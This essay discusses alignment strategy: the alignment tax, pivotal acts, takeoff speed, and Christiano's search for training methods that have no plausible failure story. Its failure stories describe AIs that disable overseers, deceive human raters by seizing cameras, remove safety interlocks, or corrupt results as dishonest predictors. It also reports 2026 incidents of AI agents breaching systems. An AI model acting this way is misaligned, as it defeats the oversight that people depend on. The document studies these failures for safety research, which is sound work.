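Anyone can build a safe AI if it doesn't have to be useful. Christiano's example is a spreadsheet. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed much of his writing on alignment, gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. So the question is how much usefulness people have to give up to make an AI safe.

Suppose the best unaligned system costs C to build and run, and an aligned system with the same abilities costs k × C. The alignment tax is the difference. In an introduction to the subject, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes. With no tax, k is 1 and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so people have to choose between unaligned AI and no AI. Christiano says we can deal with a tax between these extremes by persuading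 companies and governments to pay it, or by doing research to reduce it, which is what he worked on.

He would count a method as a success if its costs grow more slowly than the system does, so that the share spent on alignment falls towards zero. Taylor explains why he thought this might be possible. If a system can tell which of its decisions need checking, a person with X hours might be able to oversee something like X^(3/2) hours of its work:

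oversight / work = X / X^(3/2) = 1 / √X

The ratio of oversight to work falls from 10%, when the system does 1,000 hours of work with 100 hours of oversight, to 1%, when it does a million hours with 10,000. The person could spend a whole day on a decision that took the system one second, because they would review so few decisions. Taylor admits that the cleanest demonstration of the idea is impractical.

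### Why a few defectors are enough

Christiano's argument for a low alignment tax starts from his example of autonomous companies, which reinforcement learners run for profit and which could outgrow anyone's control. People who foresaw this could agree to restrict them, for instance by never letting them act on their own. But a firm that loosened the restrictions slightly would have an advantage over firms that kept them, and a few people might prefer a world that such systems control. If the systems are very powerful, a few defectors could soon overtake the majority who kept the agreement.

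An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose honest firms own 99% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while defectors own 1% and double every year. The defectors catch up when 2ᵗ = 99 × 1.1ᵗ, which takes less than eight years.

In a later interview, Christiano gave an example of how a restriction can be this much of a disadvantage. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse whatever they don't understand and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. He thought competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem at all, but he found "arms race" too narrow a name for it because the pressure doesn't depend on conflict between states.

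In 2016 Christiano thought people could probably use restrictions to manage unaligned AI, much as they have managed nuclear weapons, but with a significant risk of trouble. The risk would be higher if AI improved very fast or if politics were already tense. Governments find such rules hard to enforce even at home, and a country that restricted its own industry might fall behind a less careful one. The less developers sacrifice to align their systems, the less anyone gains by cheating, and the easier an agreement is to keep.

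Christiano also liked the standard because it is hard to fudge. Researchers can usually see that a method rules out some useful technique, but they can't tell beforehand how much the loss will matter, and they may be tempted to decide that it will probably be fine. Aiming for no loss avoids that mistake. This is a sensible way to choose research problems, but it doesn't show that a method with a moderate loss would be useless, and Christiano himself expected society to accept some loss in the end.

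### The same source of capability

Safety researchers should therefore look for a way to turn whatever makes AI capable into equally capable aligned AI, a rule Taylor lists among the intuitions behind Christiano's program. They are a small part of the AI field, so they are unlikely to invent more powerful methods than everyone else put together.

In practice, they take an unaligned system and ask why it is competent. Then they try to build an aligned system that is competent for the same reason, or find a fundamental obstruction that prevents it. A neural network is competent because gradient descent has found parameters θ that score well on some stand-in for competence, so the aligned version should come from the same kind of search:

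unaligned: find θ that scores well on competence

aligned: find θ that scores well on competence and alignment

Nobody knows how to write the alignment score, and iterated amplification is Christiano's attempt to supply it. The scheme uses the same learning method as the rest of the field but changes the training signal. Christiano also wanted the signal to keep working as the learning method improved. A hand-written reward would not, because a more capable system will find the places where the reward differs from what its engineers want. The engineers would have to keep repairing it, and developers would have to keep choosing between waiting for the repair and going ahead.

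MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent went against this rule, since a few people would have had to rebuild from scratch what thousands of others had already achieved. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2018 document reported that Soares still expected an aligned AGI, if anyone built one, to use ordinary machine learning for narrow tasks, combined with parts that don't look like current machine learning. Such a system would probably be worse at most things than the best unaligned one, but this was acceptable for MIRI's purposes if it could carry out a pivotal act.

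### One job instead of many

Arbital defines a pivotal act as any action that will still make a large positive difference in a billion years. One example is stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not qualify, because people would still be building increasingly powerful AI without knowing how to align it.

In one of Arbital's examples, developers have an AI that can design molecular machines, but they don't let it model human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. Then they copy fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster, so that each does about 27 years of thinking in a day. The researchers would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, but they could spend years working on it and checking their work while only days passed for everyone else.

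Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are bad ones, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and it makes no difference how many of them come first. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal. In this analogy, an aligned AI that stays commercially competitive for years has not solved the problem, because a black ace may still turn up.

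A pivotal act is attractive because an AI that performs one, and does little else, might be much safer to build than one that does everything. In 2017 MIRI wrote of a "minimal aligned AGI", meaning one with no more capability than it needs for the job. Some readers misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI", which would mean nearly the opposite, and had to be corrected.

Arbital concedes that most interesting tasks need general abilities, and by 2022 Yudkowsky had become much more pessimistic. *AGI Ruin* says, in a passage that *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes with approval, that any system able to carry out a pivotal act would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Preventing every other AGI project from succeeding takes a great deal of power. MIRI's requirement is narrower than Christiano's but not obviously easier to meet, since the first system that meets it must be capable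 enough to be very dangerous if misaligned.

*Pivotal act intentions* raises a political objection to the idea that a team with an aligned AGI should force all other projects to shut down, even without violence. It argues that the case for such a plan is flawed and that institutions harm themselves by adopting it. A defender of pivotal acts replied that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but that none exists, so the job falls to whoever can do it. Christiano's approach does not require anyone to take control of the world. If developers give up almost nothing by aligning their systems, most will have little reason to refuse.

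### Takeoff speed

The two requirements fit different forecasts of AI progress. Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the world before anyone builds a powerful AGI. He expects that when the first system that could seize power arrives, many companies and governments will have systems nearly as capable, and no project will be far enough ahead to stop the others. Aligned systems would then have to do well in trade, research and defence, possibly for years. Yudkowsky thinks one project could quite possibly pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time. That project would need its aligned system to do only one job, provided it finished before anyone caught up.

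To tell the forecasts apart, Christiano proposed in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. AI Impacts' version also requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards. Christiano says that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner, a description Yudkowsky thought disingenuous.

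One estimate from Christiano's side put the chance of a fast takeoff in this sense at 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines at 10–20%. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40–50%, mostly in worlds close to the boundary, and the chance of a really abrupt jump below 10%. Another writer expects a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition because superintelligence may be only a few years away, which would leave no time for a four-year doubling. A fast takeoff doesn't necessarily favour MIRI's requirement, because if AI transforms the economy in two years but five companies stay within months of each other throughout, none of them can count on being the only one able to act.

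### Wei Dai's doubts about both

Wei Dai thought both sides were too hopeful. He summarized Christiano as wanting aligned AI to match unaligned AI that uses the same mainstream techniques, and MIRI as wanting to beat unaligned AI and so prevent it from ever improving itself explosively. He added that some people at MIRI, such as Soares, might want to beat unaligned AI only because they expected a bad outcome from matching it.

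He expected alignment to put AI systems at a disadvantage for mundane reasons. An AI that makes paperclips has a simple goal, but an aligned one has a person in charge of it or a complicated procedure for working out what people value. These extra parts take work to design and maintain, give attackers more to target, and may be lost whenever developers upgrade the system. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle how large a disadvantage comes with giving a highly intelligent system good goals. If the disadvantages are all of this messy kind, researchers may never find the clear obstruction that Christiano was looking for, and could at most rule out a tiny fraction of possible designs.

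One reply tried to keep human values out of the competition. The AI would put some people in a secure place, acquire resources as ruthlessly as the paperclip maker, and hand control to the people after they had spent a hundred years thinking. It would have to understand what it means to keep them safe and obey them later, but not settle any philosophical questions. Wei Dai answered that the people would be the weak point because, unlike an AI, they can't copy themselves, spread out or move to safer hardware. His opponent thought this would matter only until somebody could run the people as software too.

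Wei Dai also worried that an aligned AI might lose by bargaining badly. Suppose two AIs of equal strength join forces, take over 100 units of resources, and toss a coin for 99 of them, leaving one for the loser. If the first AI's utility equals the amount it gets, it expects 50, the same as from an even split. If the second AI's utility is the logarithm of the amount, its expected utility falls from

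ln 50 ≈ 3.9 to ½ ln 99 + ½ ln 1 ≈ 2.3

which is as bad as settling for 10 units. An AI whose owners would hate to lose everything should refuse this deal, but it has to know enough about its owners' values to see that.

These objections are strong against a tax of exactly zero but weaker against Christiano's actual target, because an overhead that stays constant as the system grows becomes a smaller share of the total. Security might be an exception, since attackers become more capable too.

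### Slowdowns and delays

In the 2018 exchange, Yudkowsky said he might become interested in iterated amplification if, among several other conditions, it ran about 20 times slower than an unaligned system, rather than a million times slower as the million predictors would have made it. He did not believe a careful project could get a million-fold advantage over its rivals without perfect global surveillance by great powers much more trustworthy than the present ones. Christiano was the more optimistic of the two but set a stricter limit. He agreed that a million-fold slowdown was too much and said that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed".

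Yudkowsky's estimate that alignment would add two years to a project is about development time, which is a separate cost. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, had already defended a more exact version. He compared a team that cuts every corner with one that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%, and gave both the same ideas and computers. He claimed that normally

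extra time ≥ the smaller of (half the careless team's time) and (2 years)

so a two-year project would take at least one more year, and a six-year project at least two more. The careful team can't rent computers from Amazon, because it doesn't trust Amazon with the code. It can't use a huge neural network in any part of the system that people have to understand. Humans must approve the important steps, which then happen at human speed. When something strange happens, the team has to stop and find out why, where the careless team would try patches until the program ran again.

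Yudkowsky supports this by citing engineering projects that had to work the first time. NASA has produced nearly bug-free code, but at about 100 times the usual cost per line, and he thinks most of the cost of a rocket goes toward keeping it from exploding. Given these comparisons, some delay is very likely, but its length is less clear, because the careless team also has to make its system work, and much of that work may overlap with safety work.

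A rough calculation puts slowdowns and delays on the same scale. Assume, purely for illustration, that the compute available to leading developers grows five-fold a year, and that a method that is k times slower needs k times as much compute. Its users must wait t years until growth makes up the difference:

5ᵗ = k, so t = ln k / ln 5

| Slowdown | Delay in this illustration |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 years |
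| 20-fold | 1.9 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 8.6 years |

On these assumptions, the limits that Yudkowsky and Christiano set are only about five months apart, but the disadvantage matters for longer in Christiano's scenario. A project that plans a pivotal act needs to be ahead once. In one version of that plan, a very cautious group has a lead of more than a year and good enough security to keep it, and in this illustration one year is enough to make up for a five-fold slowdown. In the world Christiano expects, the users of a ten-fold slower method reach their rivals' present level after 1.4 years, but by then the rivals have advanced further. The aligned systems still do a tenth as much for the same money for as long as the competition lasts.

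### How much people would pay

On 11 December 2022, Christiano discussed these questions in writing with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour expected a race to the bottom. Christiano guessed that developers would put 5–50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how bad the risk looked. He expected concern about the risk to delay AI by three to six months if the danger was significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case that ended badly. He thought institutions and politics would make a longer delay difficult.

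Alfour guessed that alignment would get 1–5%. He agreed with the estimates of delay, and attributed much of the delay to the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, being worried about the risk. He worried mainly that the money would achieve little, because funders can't easily tell good alignment research from bad, or from public relations after a small accident. Christiano suspected that they mostly disagreed about which research counts as real progress. He thought it plausible, for instance, that using AI assistants to help people supervise AI did, and he expected Alfour to disagree.

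In the same illustration, three to six months allows a slowdown of 1.5- to 2.2-fold, and one to two years allows 5- to 25-fold. Christiano's ten-fold slowdown would then be feasible only when the danger was obvious, and only for a while.

Christiano described evidence that might make it plain. In his example, laboratory researchers give an AI a weak overseer that corrects it whenever it tries to cheat. The AI behaves well until it is clever enough to disable the overseer, then does so on its first attempt. Meanwhile, other tests suggest that the systems companies want to deploy would have a real chance of taking over. Christiano thought this would be enough to persuade the leading companies to slow down. He said they weren't slowing down in 2022 because they correctly believed that the systems of that time posed very little risk. Alfour expected that people would dismiss laboratory results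 as artificial, and that a real AI wouldn't try anything until it was likely to succeed.

### Pauses and pacing

If developers coordinate, an aligned system needs to match only the systems that others are still willing to build. Many researchers rely on some coordination of this kind. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines success so that safe developers don't have to keep up with extremely incautious ones. He also wants to consider getting the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents, and giving up some of those benefits for safety.

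Christiano also worked on coordination. The notes to his Dwarkesh Podcast interview describe him as leading the push for AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises not to exceed certain capability levels until it has suitable safeguards. Such promises are under the same pressure as the restrictions he wrote about in 2016. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

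Some companies did pause later that year. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It then stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*). Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

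The pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, while Christiano had guessed months. But he had in mind a response to signs of a planned takeover, and the companies were reacting to break-ins and agents that escaped their limits. The incidents also support his view that real failures would give some warning before a catastrophe, whereas Alfour expected an AI to wait until it could win.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but slowing down puts it at a serious disadvantage unless its rivals slow down too. Within days, Mark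 Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry had no need to slow down.

If governments agreed to the halt MIRI wants, an aligned system would not need to match unaligned ones. In its strategy update, MIRI also thought humanity had become more likely to take on a huge joint project to end the period of danger. Bourgon was still discussing an international agreement in May 2026, in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* The plan partly resembles MIRI's earlier one. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal act, and a halt that all the major powers enforced would have much the same effect without anyone having to build an AGI first.

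If such a halt held, alignment researchers could stop worrying about competitors and use methods that Christiano rejected as too inefficient. How much this helped would depend on what governments stopped. If they banned only unaligned systems and let compute keep growing, a method that was a million times slower would become practical after 8.6 years at the growth rate assumed above. If they also stopped the growth of compute, researchers would have more time to think, but the slow method would be no more practical at the end of the halt than at the beginning.

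## Searching for a training method with no known counterexample

Christiano did not want to rely on a halt. He looked for methods that are safe and competitive, and he held them to his worst-case standard. In 2021 he publicly described how he searches for such methods, and other researchers questioned him about it at length in the comments.

### The procedure

Nearly all of the search happens on paper, before anyone trains a model. It goes roughly like this:

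1. Describe a powerful AI system that developers could build with ordinary methods and that would be unaligned. Christiano calls this an unaligned benchmark, and the aligned system has to be about as capable.
2. Propose a training algorithm that might produce an aligned system with those abilities.
3. Tell a failure story, in which the algorithm produces a system that is egregiously misaligned or can't compete with the benchmark.
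4. Add detail to the story. If the details contradict each other or anything people know about the world, drop that story and look for another.
5. If the story holds up, change the algorithm so that no story of that kind works, or state an assumption about the world that rules such stories out. Then look for a new story.

Christiano typically starts with a story that has no details except that the algorithm failed and everybody died. He asks what kind of model could behave well throughout training and kill people afterwards. Then he tries to refute his own answer by looking for another model that would score better in training or that gradient descent would find more easily. If there is one, training would not have produced the first model, and the story fails.

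Christiano gives three reasons why such a high standard might make research easier. A researcher can think of one failure story much faster than they can find out how an algorithm behaves in practice. They can work on extreme toy cases, because the algorithm has to handle those too. They also don't have to predict what future AI will look like. A commenter doubted the claim about speed, arguing that a researcher has to deal with every plausible story and can't do that without understanding the algorithm thoroughly. Christiano replied that this becomes a problem only once stories are hard to find, and that researchers were a long way from that point. He seems right about the early stages, when one good story is enough to reject a proposal.

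Christiano does not think people could meet this standard for every kind of bad behaviour. He thinks developers can hope to rule out egregious misalignment completely because it is so clearly different from what they want, but lawbreaking in general seems to him much harder to rule out.

### The same loop in program synthesis

In logical notation, Christiano is trying to show that

∃m ∀w: m is safe in w and m is competitive in w

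where m is a training method and w is any plausible world. One commenter pointed out that computer scientists already have a technique for statements of this form, called counterexample-guided synthesis. They use it to make a computer write a program that gives the right output for every input.

In an example from University of Washington course notes, the task is to find a number c such that c × x = x + x for every x. One part of the software proposes a value for c, and another looks for an x where that value gives the wrong answer.

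| Round | Counterexamples so far | Proposed c | New counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | x = 1, where the answer should be 2 |
| 2 | x = 1 | 2 | none |

In the first round nothing constrains c, so the software tries 0. In the second round c has to work for x = 1, which leaves only 2. At each step the software looks either for a c that handles a short list of inputs or for an input that breaks one particular c. Both are much easier than searching over values of c and x together.

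Christiano's procedure has the same structure. He adds each failure story to a list, and the next algorithm must avoid every failure on it. But when the software finds no counterexample, it has proved that none exists, whereas Christiano may simply have failed to think of one. He also has no formal definition of "safe" or of a plausible world, so he has to judge whether a story counts.

Taylor noticed a further difficulty. Christiano needs such a method for each unaligned benchmark b that somebody might build:

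∀b ∃m ∀w: m is safe in w and competitive with b in w

She thought that if his program was doomed, the most likely reason was that finding one good AI system is far easier than matching every unaligned one.

### Human feedback

Christiano's 2021 account begins with an AI that watches the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People watch these predicted videos and rate them, and the developers train another model to predict the ratings. The AI then looks for the actions that lead to the video with the highest predicted rating.

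In the failure story, the predictive model captures more about the world than the people who rate the videos understand. The AI can therefore use the model to find plans for gaining power that the raters would not recognise. It can follow such a plan, take control of the cameras, and show people a convincing fiction. The raters like what they see, so their ratings favour the plan.

A commenter retold the story with dim-witted goblins who build a robot as intelligent as a human. They want it to assemble furniture, and they rate each video by how much finished furniture it shows. But they forget about anything they haven't seen for a couple of minutes. The robot learns to turn off its cameras, fetch furniture from the office next door, and turn the cameras back on. The goblins think it creates furniture by magic. When they notice that furniture keeps vanishing from the office, they buy more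 and ask the robot to help.

In a simpler case without cameras, an AI writes a well-researched report on a divisive moral question, and the people who rate it find it excellent. The AI chose to write it because it had calculated that the report would inflame partisanship and lead to civil war.

These stories require an AI whose plans its overseers cannot understand. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers had not really faced this situation yet. People sometimes needed a model's help to read the record of what another model had done, but only because the record was so long. The essay predates the strongest models of 2026. Even if it remains correct, these stories still count as counterexamples under Christiano's standard, because a method must also work for later systems.

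### Amplification

Iterated amplification is meant to solve this problem by giving the raters copies of an earlier model as assistants. Together, the raters and assistants are supposed to understand everything relevant that the AI being trained understands.

Translation was the hard case that people raised from about 2016. A model can learn a language from a huge amount of text without anyone explaining it. The model's overseers and their assistants may not speak that language. The model could then behave perfectly in English but seek power whenever it works in the other language.

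The overseers could try to learn the language in the same way, by dividing the text among many assistants who each study a part and pass on a summary. Christiano came to think that this fails because there are too many intermediate results for a trained model to memorise, and working them out again for each question takes too much computation. Suppose the text contains a trillion words and the assistants have to reread all of it to check one translated sentence of 20 words. They would read 50 billion words for every word they check, which is far beyond the tenfold slowdown that Christiano already considered almost hopeless.

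He thought amplification would probably also fail with very large trees of assistants, even if a model could memorise the results. He said he and his colleagues should have foreseen this, but that too many parts of the scheme might have been broken for each to get the attention it deserved.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, asked Christiano what had changed, since people had been making the translation objection for years. Christiano answered that he had always had some story about how each version of iterated amplification might fail. His optimism may have peaked while he was writing the post on ALBA, and by the time he finished it he more or less had a failure story for ALBA too. Until mid-2017 he still thought something like the scheme might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental extra ingredients. His move to more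 applied work in 2016 is much of the reason his views then changed more slowly.

So the standard Christiano described in 2021 was stricter than the one he had applied in practice. He had not given up on iterated amplification when he had a failure story for it, partly because he hoped to repair it. He said there is no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and inventing a new one.

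### Imitative generalization

Christiano next proposed imitative generalization, which he originally called learning the prior. It changes what people supervise by having them decide which general lessons a model should draw from its data.

Suppose developers have a set of cases D with known answers and want predictions about a different set D*. If both sets are small, they can pay someone to study D and make all the predictions. If only D* is large, they can pay people to predict a random sample of it, train a network on those predictions, and use the network for the rest. The network then only handles the kinds of cases it was trained on, because people have already applied what they learned from D to D*.

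When D is also too large for anyone to study, the developers need a summary of its lessons. They search for a set of notes z that makes this total as high as possible:

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing any data. The sum measures how well someone who has read the notes would predict the known answer yᵢ for each case xᵢ in D. People then use the best notes to make predictions about a sample of D*, and a network learns to imitate their predictions.

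In an invented example, developers want a network to recognise huskies, and every husky in their photographs is standing on snow. The network might learn that huskies have pointed ears or that they stand on snow, since both rules fit every photograph. A person finds the ear rule far more plausible, say by 1,000 to 1, so the notes will mention ears. But if the snow rule gave the right answer twice the probability that the ear rule did on each of ten photographs, its advantage would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which would narrowly outweigh the person's judgment.

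According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano thinks ordinary networks go wrong because they use the "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs". They favour patterns that are simple for a network, which may not be the patterns a person would find believable. A network may even contain an optimiser that predicts well only until it expects that nobody can penalise it any longer. Imitative generalization replaces the network's prior with a human one.

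In its failure story, the best notes might describe the world in terms of very small parts, like a physical simulation, with a short rule that connects those parts to the answers in D. People could use the notes to predict those answers and nothing else. They wouldn't know which parts of the simulation represented people, or whether a plan would hurt anyone, so an AI that planned with the notes could still deceive them.

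One commenter didn't see why this leads to disaster, because people would surely notice that they couldn't predict anything they cared about and would send the AI back to find a better model. But the unaligned benchmark will use the incomprehensible model if it works best. If the developers reject that model and the next best is much worse, the method fails the other half of Christiano's standard because their system is no longer competitive.

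Imitative generalization was also never a finished algorithm. Researchers who worked on it with Christiano said it had enough serious open questions to count as a research proposal. A commenter on *Notes on Learning the Prior* said it might be safe under two conditions. One was that developers find a way to learn what a model knows and let the model act only on knowledge people can interpret. Christiano and two colleagues took up the problem of finding out what a model knows later in 2021.

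### The million predictors

The 2018 exchange contains an earlier, messier example of this kind of search. Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to name a task that Christiano's scheme could not do, in effect a counterexample. Christiano's million predictors were meant to imitate a human reliably even if most of the predictors were untrustworthy. They would be varied enough that at least one would honestly predict what the human would do. Whenever the predictors disagreed enough, the developers would ask a real human and discard the predictors that had been wrong.

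Yudkowsky tried to calculate how many times they would have to ask. He imagined an amplified team whose members exchange a quadrillion messages, or 10¹⁵, and supposed that a dishonest predictor could corrupt the final result by replacing a billion of them, or 10⁹. It then has to give false messages a probability of only

ε = 10⁹ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶

and take that much away from the true ones. Each time the developers check a message against a real human, the dishonest predictor has given the true message slightly less probability than an honest predictor would. After n checks, the odds against it have grown by a factor of

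1 / (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(εn)

A million checks therefore produce odds of only e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. The developers need about seven million checks for odds of 1,000 to 1, since ln 1,000 is 6.9.

He thought the true number was higher still, because the million predictors could bet on different outcomes, like people guessing a series of coin flips. About a thousand of them could then gain an advantage of 1,000 to 1 by luck. To guard against these, the developers need odds of a million to 1, which takes about 14 million checks. At one person-day per check, that is about 38,000 person-years of work. Yudkowsky suspected that the developers would have to repeat this work for every bad predictor. If so, nearly a million bad predictors would require almost five years of work from everyone on Earth.

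Christiano's best guess was that some mathematical trick would reduce the number of checks needed to a small, fixed number per bad predictor. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. In a note added after another five minutes' thought, he said he might see how to need fewer checks by training one network to tell another's output from the real thing. The calculation shows how little a patiently cheating predictor gives away in each message if developers can only check messages at random, but it does not refute the proposal.

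He had two other objections. There are too many possible messages for the developers to list the probability of each one and see where the predictors disagree. The scheme also assumes that the honest predictor imitates the human exactly. If even the best imitation is imperfect, the developers can't use the scheme to tell honest mistakes from sabotage.

Christiano thought researchers could probably overcome these problems too. He gave up on large ensembles for other reasons, including that a million predictors would not be enough. By then he was more optimistic about verification (proving that a system won't behave badly) and transparency (understanding its internal workings).

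In the earlier exchange, Christiano's scheme still had so many open parts that Yudkowsky had to attack several versions at once, and Christiano thanked him for doing so. The 2021 procedure makes this less necessary, because someone has to state an algorithm fairly precisely before anyone looks for a way to break it.

### Where the method came from

Christiano's way of working is older than the 2018 exchange. The intuition behind it, which Taylor described in early 2017, is that people can solve almost any technical problem unless there is a good reason why they can't. Taylor attributed this intuition to Christiano's experience of technical research.

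Her example comes from statistics. A researcher trains a model on one kind of data and wants a guarantee that it will work on another kind, which a simple program can easily tell apart from the first. No method can provide this guarantee. Two models f and g may agree on all the training data,

f(x) = g(x) for every x in training

and differ in any way at all on the new data. Nothing the researcher has seen favours f over g. This is a fundamental obstruction, which imitative generalization avoids by having people provide the missing information about the new cases.

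Taylor mentions one large exception, the class of problems called NP-complete. Computer scientists have neither found a fast way to solve these problems nor proved that none exists. The class is still useful, because someone who shows that a new problem is at least as hard as these has a good reason to stop looking for a fast general solution.

If Christiano's belief is correct, researchers should alternate between proposing solutions and looking for obstructions. They should aim for the full solution until they find an obstruction that rules it out, then use that obstruction to choose a weaker goal. Taylor says this is part of why Christiano's research looks so optimistic. Christiano applied the same rule in 2018 when he answered Yudkowsky's objection about imperfect imitation, saying that such problems are reliably either impossible or much easier than the rest of alignment.

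Christiano's training also explains a lot about his approach. Filan introduces him as having finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017. Theorists in his field usually judge an algorithm by how it handles the worst case, such as a network made of two dense clusters with only two links between them. They often start with a vague idea of a hard case and make it precise later. One commenter compared his procedure with advice from Nancy Lynch, who studies what networks of computers can't do. She and her colleagues would try to prove a task impossible until they got stuck, then look for an algorithm until they got stuck again, because a task that seems impossible may turn out to be possible.

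There is much less evidence that the dispute with MIRI shaped the method. The dispute certainly produced some proposals and counterexamples, such as the ensemble that Christiano offered in answer to Yudkowsky. But when Christiano told Shah how his views had developed, he credited the many examples he had worked through and his conversations at OpenAI, mainly with Geoffrey Irving. Irving worried less about these problems because he wanted something good enough to work in practice, while Christiano focused on the worst case. Years of argument with people who were very good at imagining failures probably raised Christiano's standards, but this is an inference, and his background alone would explain the method.

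In his *AMA*, an online question session in the spring of 2021, Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, which he had always expected to return to. He also told Shah that his reason for returning was not that he had decided his algorithms weren't ready for use.

### What counts as plausible

The procedure depends heavily on which failure stories count as "plausible". No algorithm can survive if almost any story counts, but counting very few turns the worst-case standard into an ordinary one.

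Shah pressed this point with a story that seems to be a counterexample to every training method. Developers train a model with some algorithm but fail to think of some circumstance. The model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did think of and fails in the one they missed, and then that circumstance arises. Shah could not say what the circumstance would be, but there could always be one, even if amplified humans designed the training.

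Christiano said he starts from much the same place, but he then asks why this rule would make the model kill people in this circumstance. He picks a part of the story that looks doubtful, fills it in, and then picks another. He can't specify a billion parameters, so he stops after a limited number of steps and accepts the story as plausible unless something has shown that it isn't. Defenders of imitation learning have instead asked anyone who tells a story about its dangers to show that every step is plausible.

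Shah liked the method but didn't think he could use it, because he did not share the intuitions Christiano uses to decide when to stop. This is a serious limitation, since two competent researchers could apply the procedure to the same algorithm, disagree about whether it had failed, and have only further discussion to settle the matter. Christiano admits that theorists who work with graphs have an advantage, because they can specify every point and link, while nobody can fully specify a story about the world. He considers this mostly a difference of degree, since theorists rarely write out the whole graph either, and he can make some of his stories completely precise in a toy setting.

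The freedom to add assumptions creates a similar problem. Christiano's example is the strategy-stealing assumption, which says roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI would do to gain influence. If A is the assumption, the goal becomes

∃m ∀w in which A holds: m is safe in w and competitive in w

Each new assumption leaves fewer worlds to worry about and makes the result less useful if the assumption is false.

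One researcher thought the field was too reluctant to add assumptions and suggested one from his own work. He designs agents with safety interlocks that help people keep control. An agent might remove its interlocks if its predictive model wrongly predicted that this would leave its hardware untouched and increase its output. He wanted to assume that this error is very unlikely and support the assumption with experiments. This is good engineering, but it gives up the worst-case standard, because an unlikely failure can still be plausible.

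Unlike the AI agents in Anthropic's 2026 study, Christiano has no benchmark for measuring whether a method has worked, so an error of judgment can go unnoticed.

An algorithm with no known counterexample also deserves more trust the more experts have looked for one, the longer they have spent, and the more critical they were. Wei Dai worried that Christiano's approach seemed more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much discussion online. Several people, including some at MIRI, had apparently studied it without writing down their criticisms.

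### Security mindset and the lesson of cryptography

Yudkowsky asks for more than the absence of a failure story. He distinguishes ordinary paranoia, imagining attacks and defending against each, from security mindset, designing a system so that its safety depends on as few assumptions as possible. For example, an administrator with ordinary paranoia guards the file of everyone's passwords. One with security mindset also stores only scrambled versions, so that a thief who gets the file can't simply read the passwords.

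A commenter on Christiano's account arranged the possible standards in order of strictness:

| Standard | When a researcher is satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how the method works |
| Typical case | After a hard search for failures, none looks like the most likely outcome |
| Worst case | After a hard search, no plausible failure is left |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, no logically and physically possible failure is left |
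| Security mindset | There is also an argument that the method won't fail, with concrete and very probable premises |

The commenter placed Christiano at the worst case and MIRI at security mindset. Christiano saw little difference between the worst case and ordinary paranoia, because he was happy for the remaining failure stories to become increasingly far-fetched until they were obviously absurd. He described security mindset as going further in the same direction before stopping. A researcher who has searched long enough without finding a failure story can start asking why there seems to be none, and try to turn the answer into an argument that none exists. But he expected experiments to replace much of the theory before anyone got that far.

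So on this question he and Yudkowsky differ less about method than about when to stop. The difference still matters because a list of failed attacks and an argument from premises provide different kinds of evidence. A critic can check each premise of an argument, and the designers know what they are relying on. The strength of a list of failed attacks depends on the attackers' imagination, and a superintelligent system might think of an attack they missed.

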